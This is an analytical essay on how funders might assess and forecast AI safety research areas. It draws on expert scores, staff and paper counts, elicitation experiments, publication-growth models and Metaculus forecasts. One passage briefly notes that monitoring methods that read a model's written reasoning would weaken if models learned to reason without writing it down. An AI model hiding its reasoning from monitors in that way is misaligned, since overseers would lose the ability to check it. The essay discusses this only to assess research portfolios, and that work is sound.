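Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, scored ten areas in 2020 and considered whether each already had enough researchers, which O'Brien and colleagues did not ask directly. He rated how helpful each area was to "existential safety", meaning the prevention of risks comparable to human extinction. He also rated how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. The last two columns of the table show his helpfulness scores multiplied by his neglect scores, a calculation he did not make himself.

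| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (predicted) | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 | 24 | 18 |
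| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Critch ranked interpretability second but expected it to fall to joint fifth by 2030. He expected it to stay equally helpful but become less neglected, because companies would invest in it for commercial reasons. The large number of interpretability papers since then fits his prediction about neglect, although a score out of ten is too vague to check properly.

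Critch's scores also come with reasons, unlike the survey's averages. He rated preference learning low because he expected it mainly to help companies sell products sooner, leaving society less time to agree on treaties. He acknowledged that this view was unpopular. He rated interpretability high, partly because governments find it easier to demand something researchers have already shown to be feasible. A funder who believes that preference learning research won't change how quickly companies deploy powerful systems can reject his score for it and keep the one for interpretability.

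### Papers per head

Estimates of staff numbers would give a more objective measure of neglect, and papers per staff member would give a rough measure of productivity. The Shallow Review, a recurring catalogue of research agendas, lists papers, funders and ranges for the number of full-time staff. Its first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, warned that its categories overlap substantially and that it was not mainly meant to direct donations. The following comparison uses data from a later edition.

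| Agenda | Papers listed | Estimated staff | Papers per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding: splitting a model's internal activity into features people can interpret | 44 | 50–100 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.4–4.4 |
| Natural abstractions: a theory of how different minds come to share concepts | 10 | 1–10 | 1–10 |

Depending on the true staff numbers, researchers on control were anywhere from half to ten times as productive as those on sparse coding. Researchers on natural abstractions might have been the most productive by a wide margin, or less productive than those on control. The ranges are too wide to rank the three areas.

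Narrower ranges would not remove the other problems. The catalogue's compilers choose which papers to list, and some researchers may work on several agendas at once. *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* noted that as parts of the field became mainstream, it became hard to find everyone who did not post on the forums where the compilers look. An agenda looks more productive when people are missing from the count and less productive when papers are, and the two errors may not cancel out. The table is more useful for finding out who works on an agenda and who funds it.

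### What the next grant achieves

Even exact staff numbers would give only an area's average return so far. A new grant earns the marginal return, which is what the area produces with the extra money. When returns diminish, the marginal return is lower than the average.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that returns to research are often roughly logarithmic. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, and each doubling of effort is equally likely to be the one that solves it. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then adds the same chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000, with a hundredth of the additional effort. Across many such problems, expected results grow with the logarithm of total effort, so the return on the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If two fields are equally important but one has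 ten times the funding, the next dollar achieves a tenth as much in the better-funded field.

This is a reasonable default, but some work produces nothing below a minimum scale. That may be true of the security areas that experts considered important but hard to advance with $10 million. The first few million dollars might achieve little there, while the next $50 million might achieve a lot.

An invented example shows how averages can mislead. Suppose that spending s million dollars on a research area prevents k × ln(1 + s) units of harm. The constant k reflects how valuable the area's problems are, and is 100 for area A and 20 for area B.

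| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending so far | $20 million | $1 million |
| Results so far | 304 | 14 |
| Average results per $1 million | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| Added by the next $1 million | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Added by the next $10 million | 38.9 | 35.8 |

Area A is more productive on average, but a grant of $1 million does almost twice as much in area B. With $10 million, giving everything to A achieves more than giving everything to B, because B's returns fall quickly as funding increases. Giving $6.5 million to A and $3.5 million to B does better still, adding about 47 units. At that point the last dollar achieves the same in both areas, so moving money between them gains nothing. If returns are logarithmic, a funder should therefore spread money widely but unequally.

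The marginal return on a donation also depends on what other funders do. Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, gave this as one reason for ending a series of annual reviews of AI safety organisations. If a large funder supports an organisation, a small donor's gift mostly replaces money the large funder would have given. If the large funder has turned the organisation down, there is a high chance the small donor is wrong to support it. This argument depends on the large funder adjusting its grants and judging well, but it shows how a productive organisation can be a poor choice for a particular donor.

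Uncertainty is another reason to support several areas. Suppose a funder backs ten approaches to preventing the same harm, each with a 30% chance of working, and one success would be enough. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 97%. Now suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each approach still has a 30% chance of working, but the chance that at least one works is only about 60%, and adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption cannot raise it above 60%.

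Safety research has shared assumptions like this. Several methods look for danger in the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and all would become less effective if models learned to reason without writing it down. The later Shallow Review table helps a little, since it labels many agendas by how difficult a version of the alignment problem they are designed for. It lists sparse coding under the average case and control under the worst case. A funder whose agendas all target the average case is less diversified than the number of agendas suggests. Agendas can also lose funding together, and the table lists the same funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for many of them. Bibliometric work can describe a portfolio, as when Ilya Rahkovsky and others compared funders' support for areas forecast to grow, but finding shared assumptions takes someone who understands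 the research.

### Testing the judges

An expert's valuations can be tested for consistency even when nobody knows the true values, because valuations that contradict one another can't all be right. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) tested six researchers associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They valued 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

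The answers were often inconsistent. One participant's comparisons implied that one work was 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the figure at 33 when he compared the two directly. Another participant took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet one of his ratios was 10 by one route and 50,000 by another. The participants ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed much more about how much the works differed in value. One participant's values spanned about 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and another's spanned almost 13.

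For a funder, the size of the differences between research areas matters as much as their order. If areas differ by a factor of a thousand, a funder should put most of its money into the best few, but a broad mix loses much less if the factor is five. The promise scores in the 2025 survey differ by less than a factor of five, partly because a five-point scale can't show much larger differences. The huge range across Sempere's 15 works probably exaggerates the differences between areas, because those works were far more varied than the areas of one field. One commenter cited an argument that charities within a field probably differ by less than a factor of five.

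Participants had spent only an hour or two on the task. One of them, Linch Zhang, objected that the effect of research depends on specific chains of events, such as a report changing one funder's decision, and that he had little intuition about these without careful thought. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* addresses the statistical problem of turning such comparisons into values. Better statistics can reduce random error but can't correct for facts the judges never looked up.

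Discussion may bring experts' estimates closer together. In a second experiment, Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), six researchers valued nine grants, first with the comparison app and then by comparing each grant with a reference grant and ultimately with a year's work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, one person's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the participants' estimates mostly agreed with one another. Overlapping intervals can overstate agreement, though. For one grant all six overlapped, but one of them ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost anything. Sempere treats the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy, since social pressure could also produce it, and suggests checking it against a separate group that makes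 its own estimates. This would be practical, since the exercise took roughly three to five hours per grant.

For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step between a grant and its effect. His example is a research group on AI governance at Oxford. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the company responsible, and an increase in the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reported a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, but the numbers multiply to 0.162%, and he seems to have included the 50% a second time. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52%. An estimate that changes this easily can't show which of two good grants is better. But because he wrote out the steps, readers can check his reasoning and find the error, which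 they couldn't do if he had only given a score such as 4 out of 5.

These experiments test whether experts agree with themselves and with one another, not whether their judgements match the results of the research. *How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) distinguishes research that works from research that other good researchers think is good, and argues that only one of these tests is available for aligning superintelligent AI. If that test is the opinion of other researchers, a field could agree on its best work and still be wrong. The problem is less serious for many of the areas that ranked highly in the 2025 survey. For example, researchers can check whether a test for cyber capabilities predicts what a model can do on real networks.

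Past grants offer a more direct test, because their results are known. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announced $875,150 for 21 grantees, chosen through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what the fund's early grantees had done. He relied on public information and consulted few other people, which took less effort but could miss work that never became public. He kept a more detailed version private, because a mistaken public judgement could harm people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. Outsiders therefore can't check the detailed verdicts. A stronger test would compare the grantmakers' original scores with later results for both funded and rejected applicants.

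Larks's reviews came closest to measuring productivity by expert judgement. For six years, Larks assessed the output of AI safety organisations and compared it with each organisation's budget. Larks stopped in 2022, citing the time involved, a growing number of conflicts of interest and the dominance of large funders.

### Experts with a stake in the answer

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid, because the people who know an area best usually work in it and may benefit if it gets a high rating. O'Brien and colleagues used papers as examples of each area and recruited largely among those papers' lead authors. They invited 515 people to rate areas within their expertise, and about a tenth took part. Someone who thinks an area is hopeless has probably left it or never joined, and so is less likely to rate it.

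O'Brien and colleagues reply that asking everyone about their own field should spread the bias more evenly. If each group inflated its scores by the same amount, the ranking would not change much. The ratings also contain plenty of criticism. For example, the ten people who rated the use of AI feedback in training gave it an average of only 2.8 for tractability. Sempere's first experiment gives mixed evidence about self-interest, since Zhang valued one of his own works more highly than the other participants did but was among the lower raters of another of his works.

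Even so, the survey can't show that the inflation was equal, because responses were anonymous. Different small groups rated different areas, so a generous group and a promising area look the same in the results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys record each respondent's field and include it in the analysis. Having everyone rate a few of the same areas would also help reveal which groups are generous. Researchers from neighbouring fields could add ratings, since they gain less from praising the area, although they also know less about it. A funder could then ask both groups to explain any large gap between their scores.

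## Forecasting which research areas will grow

Experts have a stake in their own fields, and a survey with three raters for an area can't show which of them is usually right. Statistical forecasters instead use publication data, where they argue that growing attention to an area shows up early. When researchers move into an area, they publish papers there, cite one another's recent work and begin to appear in leading journals, often while the area is still small. A computer can also make thousands of forecasts and compare each one with what happened. Luck can't explain a high success rate across that many cases, though it may explain why an expert who names five areas is right about three.

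*A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) illustrates the idea with graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. When researchers discovered a scalable way to make it in 2004, several communities already worked with graphite and could use the method at once. Over the next several years, many researchers moved into graphene from work on carbon nanotubes, single crystals and electronic properties. Because a migration like this takes years, a forecaster who notices it early has time to alert a funder.

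### What counts as a good forecast

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, tested this idea from 2011 to 2017 in a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). FUSE aimed to warn analysts about emerging technical areas two to five years ahead, using scientific papers and patents in English and Chinese. Earlier government programmes had studied a few dozen areas case by case, but FUSE was meant to find indicators that worked across many disciplines.

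According to the 2020 paper, which FUSE's founding manager co-wrote, the programme's primary challenge was defining success. The teams tried ranking groups of documents by how "emergent" they were and comparing the ranking with expert opinion, which tests agreement with experts more than accuracy. They also ranked technical terms and checked how often authors used them later. Small counts made growth rates unstable, results depended on where the teams set the threshold for "emerging", and information from after the forecast date leaked into the training data.

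The score also had to make sense to the analysts who would use the forecasts. After consulting them, the programme settled on a comparison with storm warnings. At three days' notice, a good forecaster of major storms is right about one time in three and misses about half of the storms that occur. The Critical Success Index, a standard measure in weather forecasting, combines the two kinds of error:

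Critical Success Index = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of correct warnings, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and FN (false negatives) is the number of storms that nobody predicted. Suppose 100 storms occur and a forecaster issues 150 warnings, of which 50 are right. Precision, the share of warnings that are right, is 50 ÷ 150, or 33%. Recall, the share of storms predicted, is 50 ÷ 100, or 50%. The index is TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN), which here is 50 ÷ (50 + 100 + 50), or 25%. This index became the benchmark for forecasting research.

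The index ignores correct predictions that nothing will happen, which is sensible when the event is rare. If 4% of research areas grow fast, someone who always predicts "no growth" is right 96% of the time but has an index of zero. The 25% benchmark is only an analogy, because a funder who moves a five-year programme into the wrong area may lose far more than someone who boards up a window after a false alarm.

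### Growth measured from the peak

Klavans and colleagues sorted tens of millions of papers from the Scopus database into about 100,000 research clusters. They made one map from papers published up to 2012 and added later papers to it as they appeared. They made a second map from papers published up to early 2019.

They then asked whether a cluster's publication share would grow by more than 8% a year. They called this exceptional growth, and later work calls it extreme growth. The forecast looks three years ahead, but the growth rate starts from the cluster's peak year, the year of its highest share up to the time of the forecast:

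annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1 ÷ years between them) − 1

Suppose a cluster's share peaked at 0.0100% of all papers in 2012, fell to 0.0090% in 2014 and reached 0.0136% in 2017. For a forecast made in 2014, growth over the next three years is 14.8% a year. Measured over the five years from the 2012 peak, it is only 6.3% a year, so the cluster fails the test. It would have needed a share of about 0.0147% in 2017 to pass. The shares are invented, but the growth rates match an example that Klavans and colleagues plot. Measuring from the peak avoids counting a cluster that is merely recovering from a dip as a new growth area, but it also delays recognition of some real revivals.

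The 8% threshold comes from business, where portfolio analysts have long used revenue growth of 10% a year to separate strong opportunities from weaker ones. Scientific publishing as a whole grows by roughly 2% a year, so 8% growth in share corresponds to about 10% growth in papers. The threshold doesn't mark any particular change in a research area. A cluster growing by 7.9% counts as a failure and one growing by 8.1% as a success, even though a funder would hardly notice the difference.

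### Four signs of growth

Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators with probit analysis, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. They added indicators one at a time and stopped when another would have improved the fit only slightly. Four remained:

| Indicator | How it is calculated | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Youth of the papers | Average of 1 ÷ (age + 1) for papers from the past ten years | 0.473 |
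| Growth stage | 1 ÷ (years since the peak + 1) | 0.292 |
| Leading journals | Number of papers in the top 250 journals that year | 0.113 |
| Shift to newer references | How recent the cited work is, compared with the cluster's own past ten years | 0.100 |

The score for ranking clusters is a weighted sum of the four indicators, after putting them on a common scale. Adding cluster size to these four made almost no difference.

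Growth stage alone is a strong predictor of extreme growth. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those at their peak went on to grow extremely, compared with 7% of those one year past their peak and four of the 13,150 more than five years past it. Part of this pattern follows from the definition of extreme growth. A cluster at its peak has to raise its share by 26% in three years, while one that peaked five years ago has to regain the share it has lost and then exceed its old peak by 85%.

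A simple rule to compare with the full score is to flag every cluster at its peak. By these figures, the rule would have flagged 5,397 clusters in 2013 and caught 967 of the 1,177 that had extreme growth, for an index of 17%. Any more elaborate model should do clearly better.

### Results by field

The full score did better. The table shows its results for 2014 forecasts on the older map, for clusters with at least 20 papers. The shares of clusters that grew and the index values are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

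| Field | Clusters | Share that grew extremely | Precision | Recall | Critical Success Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% | 38% |
| Computing | 3,261 | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% | 35% |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 3.6% | 42.1% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% | 26% |
| Basic physics | 877 | 1.1% | 35.7% | 50.0% | 26% |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% | 25% |
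| Infectious disease | 971 | 2.2% | 31.0% | 42.9% | 22% |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% | 22% |
| Politics, law, economics and management | 4,473 | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% | 13% |

Six of the nine fields reached the benchmark. Across all nine, about 35% of the flagged clusters had extreme growth, compared with 3.8% of clusters overall, so the score was about nine times as successful as random picking. Klavans and colleagues suggest that early signs of growth in politics and climate research may appear in popular media and online before they appear in journals. If so, AI policy research could be harder to forecast than technical safety work.

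The forecasts did well in computing, the field most relevant to AI safety. Of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores in 2014, eight had extreme growth by 2017, including the "internet of things" (54.8% a year) and software-defined networks (45.9%). The other two fell well short, at 4.4% and −1.0%.

The test was easier than a real forecast in two respects. Klavans and colleagues set the number of clusters they flagged at one and a half times the number that later grew, which nobody knows in advance. They had also estimated the weights from forecasts for 2013 and 2014 on the same map, so the 2014 results don't test the weights on new data. This probably improved the results only slightly, because there were only four weights and more than 160,000 cases. On the newer map, six of nine fields again reached the benchmark with the same weights, although the clusters on that map reflected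 citations made after 2014.

A more serious limitation is that small clusters are hard to forecast. When Klavans and colleagues included clusters with fewer than 20 papers, neither map reached an index of 25% in any year. A cluster that goes from five papers to seven in three years already counts as extreme growth, so chance plays a large part. Forecasts were also less reliable for the smaller clusters above the cut-off. Of the ten computing clusters with the highest scores for 2014 on the newer map, the five largest all had extreme growth, but only one of the five smallest did. Two of the four that didn't had no clear topic.

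The outcome also depends on how an analyst draws the clusters. Software-defined networks grew by 45.9% a year between 2014 and 2017 on the older map, but by 24.7% on the newer one. Both rates pass the test, but a topic nearer the threshold could pass on one map and fail on the other without any change in what researchers did.

Klavans and colleagues regard three to four years as the best range for this kind of forecast. Publication delays make forecasts of less than two years impractical, and beyond five years the structure of research may have changed too much. Boyack and Klavans (2022) publicly released part of the evidence in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, which contains 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters and records which clusters had extreme growth in the three and four years after 2016.

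### Comparing funders

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, applied the method to the 55,975 clusters in CSET's Map of Science that were large enough to forecast. They ranked the clusters and predicted extreme growth for the top 2,000, or 3.6%, between May 2020 and May 2023. They kept the weights from the earlier work but replaced one of the four indicators, the shift to newer references, with how recently other papers had cited the cluster.

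Rahkovsky and colleagues tested the method on three past periods, starting in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and redrew the map nine times for each because clustering is partly random. The average Critical Success Index was 17%, well below the benchmark and about what the simple rule of flagging every cluster at its peak would have scored on the older Scopus map in 2013. The comparison is rough because the data differ, and they note that citation links were sparser in their combined database, which makes growth harder to predict. For AI clusters, scores averaged 19% but ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because each redrawing produced a different set of AI clusters.

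Of 600 clusters in which most papers were about AI, the model flagged 161, or 26.8%. Rahkovsky and colleagues then compared the portfolios of six large funders. They counted a funder as a contributor to a cluster if the cluster's papers acknowledged that funder more often than was typical across AI clusters. The table shows how many of each funder's clusters the model predicted would have extreme growth.

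| Funder | Share of its AI clusters with an extreme-growth forecast |
|---|---|
| European Research Council | 36.2% |
| US National Science Foundation | 35.0% |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | 30.7% |
| US National Institutes of Health | 30.0% |
| Japan Society for the Promotion of Science | 26.7% |
| European Commission | 21.9% |
| All AI clusters | 26.8% |

All six organisations say they fund higher-risk research, but Rahkovsky and colleagues conclude that the organisations' support for areas with extreme-growth forecasts was only slightly above what chance would produce. A funder can use this comparison to see whether its portfolio leans towards new or established areas, but the ranking doesn't measure good judgement. Japan's society, for example, supports robotics partly because the country wants robots for elder care, regardless of the growth forecast. The comparison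 also doesn't show whether a funder started the growth in an area or joined after others had.

The forecasts included several safety topics. Among general AI clusters, interpretable machine learning ranked first and bias and fairness ranked fourth. A cluster on adversarial neural networks ranked fourth in computer vision. Every funder except China's contributed more than its typical share to both the interpretability and the fairness clusters. Later conferences had many interpretability papers, which fits the forecast but doesn't show whether the interpretability cluster passed the 8% threshold. CSET has since redrawn the map, so checking would require rebuilding the old cluster.

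### How much the model added in practice

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs the public version of the map, kept using this model. ETO later reported in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* that the model's precision was only about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten of the clusters it flagged did not grow extremely.

Precision of 10% is worse than the earlier tests implied. The Critical Success Index cannot exceed precision, because it has the same numerator and a larger denominator, so the tests' average index of 17% meant an average precision of at least 17%. ETO does not explain the drop. The model used weights that Klavans and colleagues had estimated from another database for 2013 and 2014, and research publishing may have changed since then, especially during the pandemic.

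Whether 10% precision is useful depends on the base rate. ETO reports that extreme growth occurs in fewer than 9% of clusters. If that rate applies to the clusters ETO used to evaluate the old model, picking clusters at random would have been right almost as often. But that figure comes from ETO's description of the data for its new model, and may cover a different set of clusters. Only about 4% of the larger clusters that Klavans and colleagues studied had extreme growth. At that base rate, 10% precision would be two and a half times as good as chance.

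ETO's *Documentation* for the cluster data states that about 5% of clusters currently have an extreme-growth forecast. The following table applies that rate and a precision of 10% to 1,000 imaginary clusters.

| | Base rate of 9% | Base rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that grow extremely | 90 | 40 |
| Clusters flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 5 | 5 |
| Correct flags expected from random picking | 4.5 | 2 |
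| Growing clusters missed | 85 | 35 |
| Critical Success Index | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Even under the more favourable assumption, the model would have missed 35 of 40 growing clusters and fallen far short of the storm-warning benchmark. A funder who used its flags to choose research areas would have been relying mostly on false alarms.

ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, past publication counts, document types and number of international collaborations. ETO trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, using 80% of the clusters and keeping 20% for testing. Few clusters show extreme growth, so the network could have appeared accurate by never predicting it. To prevent this, ETO gave the extreme-growth clusters extra weight by repeating them in the training data.

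ETO first considered improving the old probit model, which would have been easier to explain, but chose the network because of its "huge gains in predictive power" on the test data. Being harder to explain is a drawback, because FUSE's managers had found that analysts wanted forecasts they could understand, and a funder can more easily question a score built from four indicators than one built from 141.

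The test is also limited because ETO held out clusters but not later years. Suppose the spread of language models after 2022 made hundreds of AI clusters grow at once. A network trained on most of those clusters could learn what they looked like just before the boom and then recognise the rest. This would raise its test score without showing that it could predict the next boom. ETO has published the code for training and evaluating the network, so outsiders can inspect the method, but licences prevent it from releasing the full article data behind the clusters, which makes an independent test harder.

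The strongest evidence will come from scoring the network's own forecasts. With data updated in July 2026, the network predicts growth over 2026, 2027 and 2028, so nobody can fully score these forecasts until 2029.

### Using the map for safety research

ETO's *Map of Science* now contains more than 91,000 clusters, and anyone can search for those with an extreme-growth forecast. The two AI examples in ETO's announcement of the new model are AI agents in space exploration and vision-language models for controlling robots. Neither is a safety topic by name, though work on either could raise safety questions.

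A funder can combine the map's AI safety filter with the growth forecast. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the map, the filter shows clusters in which at least 10% of recent articles are about safety. This standard is loose enough that a computer vision cluster could pass if 10% of its articles dealt with robustness, and all of its growth might come from the other 90%. Toner and Acharya required an estimated 40% when they chose safety clusters by hand. A user can raise the threshold in the map's advanced filters, which would be wise before relying on a growth forecast.

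Some safety areas may be too small to get their own forecast, and a higher threshold does not help with that. ETO makes forecasts only for clusters with at least 20 articles in the past 12 months. The three-conference count described earlier included nine papers on control and five on model organisms in eight years. These areas have papers elsewhere too, but they may still lack their own clusters. Their papers would then be part of larger clusters, where a surge in work on control might hardly affect the total. The forecasts would therefore be least useful to a funder trying to spot an important safety area while it is still small, which is when early warning would be most valuable.

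The map also leaves out unpublished research, and its data for the latest one or two years are incomplete. A laboratory could expand a safety team and produce useful results well before the forecast changed.

A funder can start a simple test of the safety forecasts now. It could download the map's list of clusters and save every safety cluster with enough papers, noting which ones ETO has flagged. It would also need to record the papers in each cluster, because ETO sometimes redraws the clusters, most recently in 2025, when it began using similarities in text as well as citations. In 2029, the funder could calculate the share of flagged clusters that grew extremely and compare it with the share of all the saved clusters that did.

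### Growth in papers and growth in results

Even an accurate forecast of this kind predicts papers, but funders want results. An area can grow because it is easy to publish on, as Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect of some safety topics, because it has a fashionable name, or because a company is hiring in it. Conversely, a small group might solve an important problem and leave little for others to publish on. The forecast would then be correct to show no growth, even though the money was well spent.

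Probasco and Schoeberl (2024), in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, accept that "data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions" and use growth data to direct experts' attention to areas they might not have considered. They found 34,387 clusters containing papers linked to the US Department of Defense, then narrowed the list to no more than about 20, mainly by selecting clusters that were heavily cited in other areas. They gave this list to AI researchers with defence experience, who judged whether the work mattered and discussed what it might mean for the department.

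Supporters of growth forecasts can also reply that a funder needs to know which areas other people will move into, since a grant made today may support work for three years or more. A growth forecast is a more systematic way to predict crowding than Critch's personal scores for 2030.

As a research area grows, crowding could reduce what each additional dollar achieves. This rough estimate assumes that returns to research are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, and that the total effort in an area grows as fast as its yearly papers. An area at the threshold for extreme growth grows about 10% a year, so after three years its total effort is a third larger and an additional dollar achieves about 25% less. If an area grew as fast as software-defined networks did on the older map, an additional dollar would achieve about two thirds less. A funder might therefore enter early and leave as others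 arrive, or fund a neighbouring problem that the newcomers are likely to overlook.

This reply depends on accurate forecasts. With precision of 10%, about nine out of ten areas that a funder avoided would never have become crowded. The reply also assumes that an area's problems stay equally valuable as researchers arrive. Researchers moved into graphene because a new method had made previously impractical work possible, so a funder who saw only crowding would have stayed away just as the opportunities improved. Publication counts look similar whether or not opportunities have improved, so a funder has to ask what the newcomers can now do that they couldn't do before.

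## Forecasts of research output and results by people and language models

A human forecaster can use information that no publication database holds. They may know that a laboratory is hiring for a new team, or that a method that looks good in print has failed for everyone who tried it. Supporters of forecasting want to collect this knowledge through precise questions. For example, they might ask an expert how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, an outside team will use a named auditing method to find the planted flaws in at least eight of ten test models. The expert's answer can be checked against what happens, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5 for an area's tractability.

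Forecasters answer such questions with probabilities, so a funder learns how sure they are. Once enough questions have resolved, the funder can give accurate forecasters more weight. Averaging many forecasts also cancels some individual errors. Forecasters can predict results too, which the growth models cannot. Writing good questions takes work, which is one reason Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) try to automate both writing and resolving them in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

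### How many safety papers?

Papers are the easiest research output to ask about, because anyone can count them later. Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts of events, ran a series of questions about arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. The first to resolve, Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020), covered the six months from 14 December 2020. Metaculus' one-year question (2021) and Metaculus' two-year question (2021) started one and two months later, respectively. Metaculus also asked about reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), natural language processing, and few-shot learning (learning a task from a few examples). The table compares the community prediction (the median of users' forecasts) with the result.

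| Subject and period | Forecasters | Community median | Result | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, interpretability or explainability, six months | 84 | 287 | 260 | 10% |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability, one year | 39 | 583 | 560 | 4% |
| Safety, interpretability or explainability, two years | 31 | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning, six months | 60 | 1,748 | 1,590 | 10% |
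| Reinforcement learning, one year | 37 | 4,031 | 3,375 | 19% |
| Natural language processing, one year | 42 | 9,585 | 8,066 | 19% |
| Few-shot learning, six months | 74 | 749 | 744 | 1% |
| Few-shot learning, one year | 37 | 1,787 | 1,671 | 7% |
| Few-shot learning, two years | 31 | About 4,410 | About 4,090 | 8% |

All nine medians were too high. The errors probably have a common cause, since the questions overlap in time and many of the same people may have answered them, so they are weaker evidence of a bias than nine independent errors would be. The forecasters' ranges were better than the medians suggest. For the two-year safety question, the middle half of the community's forecast ran from 1,184 to 1,763, which includes the result. The results of the other two safety questions also fell inside the middle half. For reinforcement learning over one year, however, the result was well below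 Metaculus' range of 3,805 to 4,269.

The shorter safety questions were easier than they look because each question stayed open for the first two months of its counting period. Before giving a final answer, forecasters could count the papers from a third of the six-month period, but only a twelfth of the two-year period.

Comparing the forecasts with a simple rule helps to show how much skill they needed. The rule assumes that papers keep appearing at the rate of the six-month period, 260 every half-year. It gives 520 papers for one year, 7% too low, and 1,040 for two years, 14% too low. The community's forecast was closer for one year but further off for two, because the community expected much faster growth than occurred. The comparison slightly favours the rule, since nobody knew the full six-month count when the longer questions closed. Still, a funder would have lost little accuracy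 by relying on the rule.

The safety questions came from a tournament with cash prizes that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He used Metaculus's own weighted forecast rather than the figure in the table, but he also found that forecasters overestimated publication counts. They overestimated computing power too, and underestimated progress on benchmarks. He found no bias across the questions as a whole because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A forecaster who looks unbiased on AI in general may still be consistently wrong about research output.

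One possible explanation Prieto describes is that AI advanced surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind. He gives reasons to doubt it. Over six months, the number of new papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field, and most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

The forecasts in the tournament were only slightly better than chance. On a scale where treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero, they averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on Metaculus. About 70% scored above zero. Questions with more forecasters did not have better scores, but every question had at least 25, which may be enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. An earlier Metaculus series on AI, whose forecasters included AI safety experts as well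 as top Metaculus users, averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions. Specialist knowledge may have helped, or the earlier questions may just have been easier.

Metaculus' question for 2021 through 2026 will be a larger test of the safety forecasts. It is due to resolve on 31 December 2026, and its latest estimate is 7,121 papers. In January 2025, the middle half of the community forecast ran from 4,700 to 10,150 papers. The question stopped taking forecasts the next month.

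The resolved questions imply about 560 papers in 2021 and 650 in 2022, which allows a rough check on whether 7,121 is plausible. For the total to reach 7,121, the yearly number would have to grow by about 35% a year, to around 2,200 in 2026. Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS grew much faster than that, at least doubling every year from 2022 to 2025. If the arXiv count also doubled every year after 2022, the total would have passed 10,150 by the end of 2025. The arXiv count probably grew more slowly than the conference count, because it includes explainability, which was already established in 2021. Even so, this forecast could well turn out too low, unlike the earlier ones.

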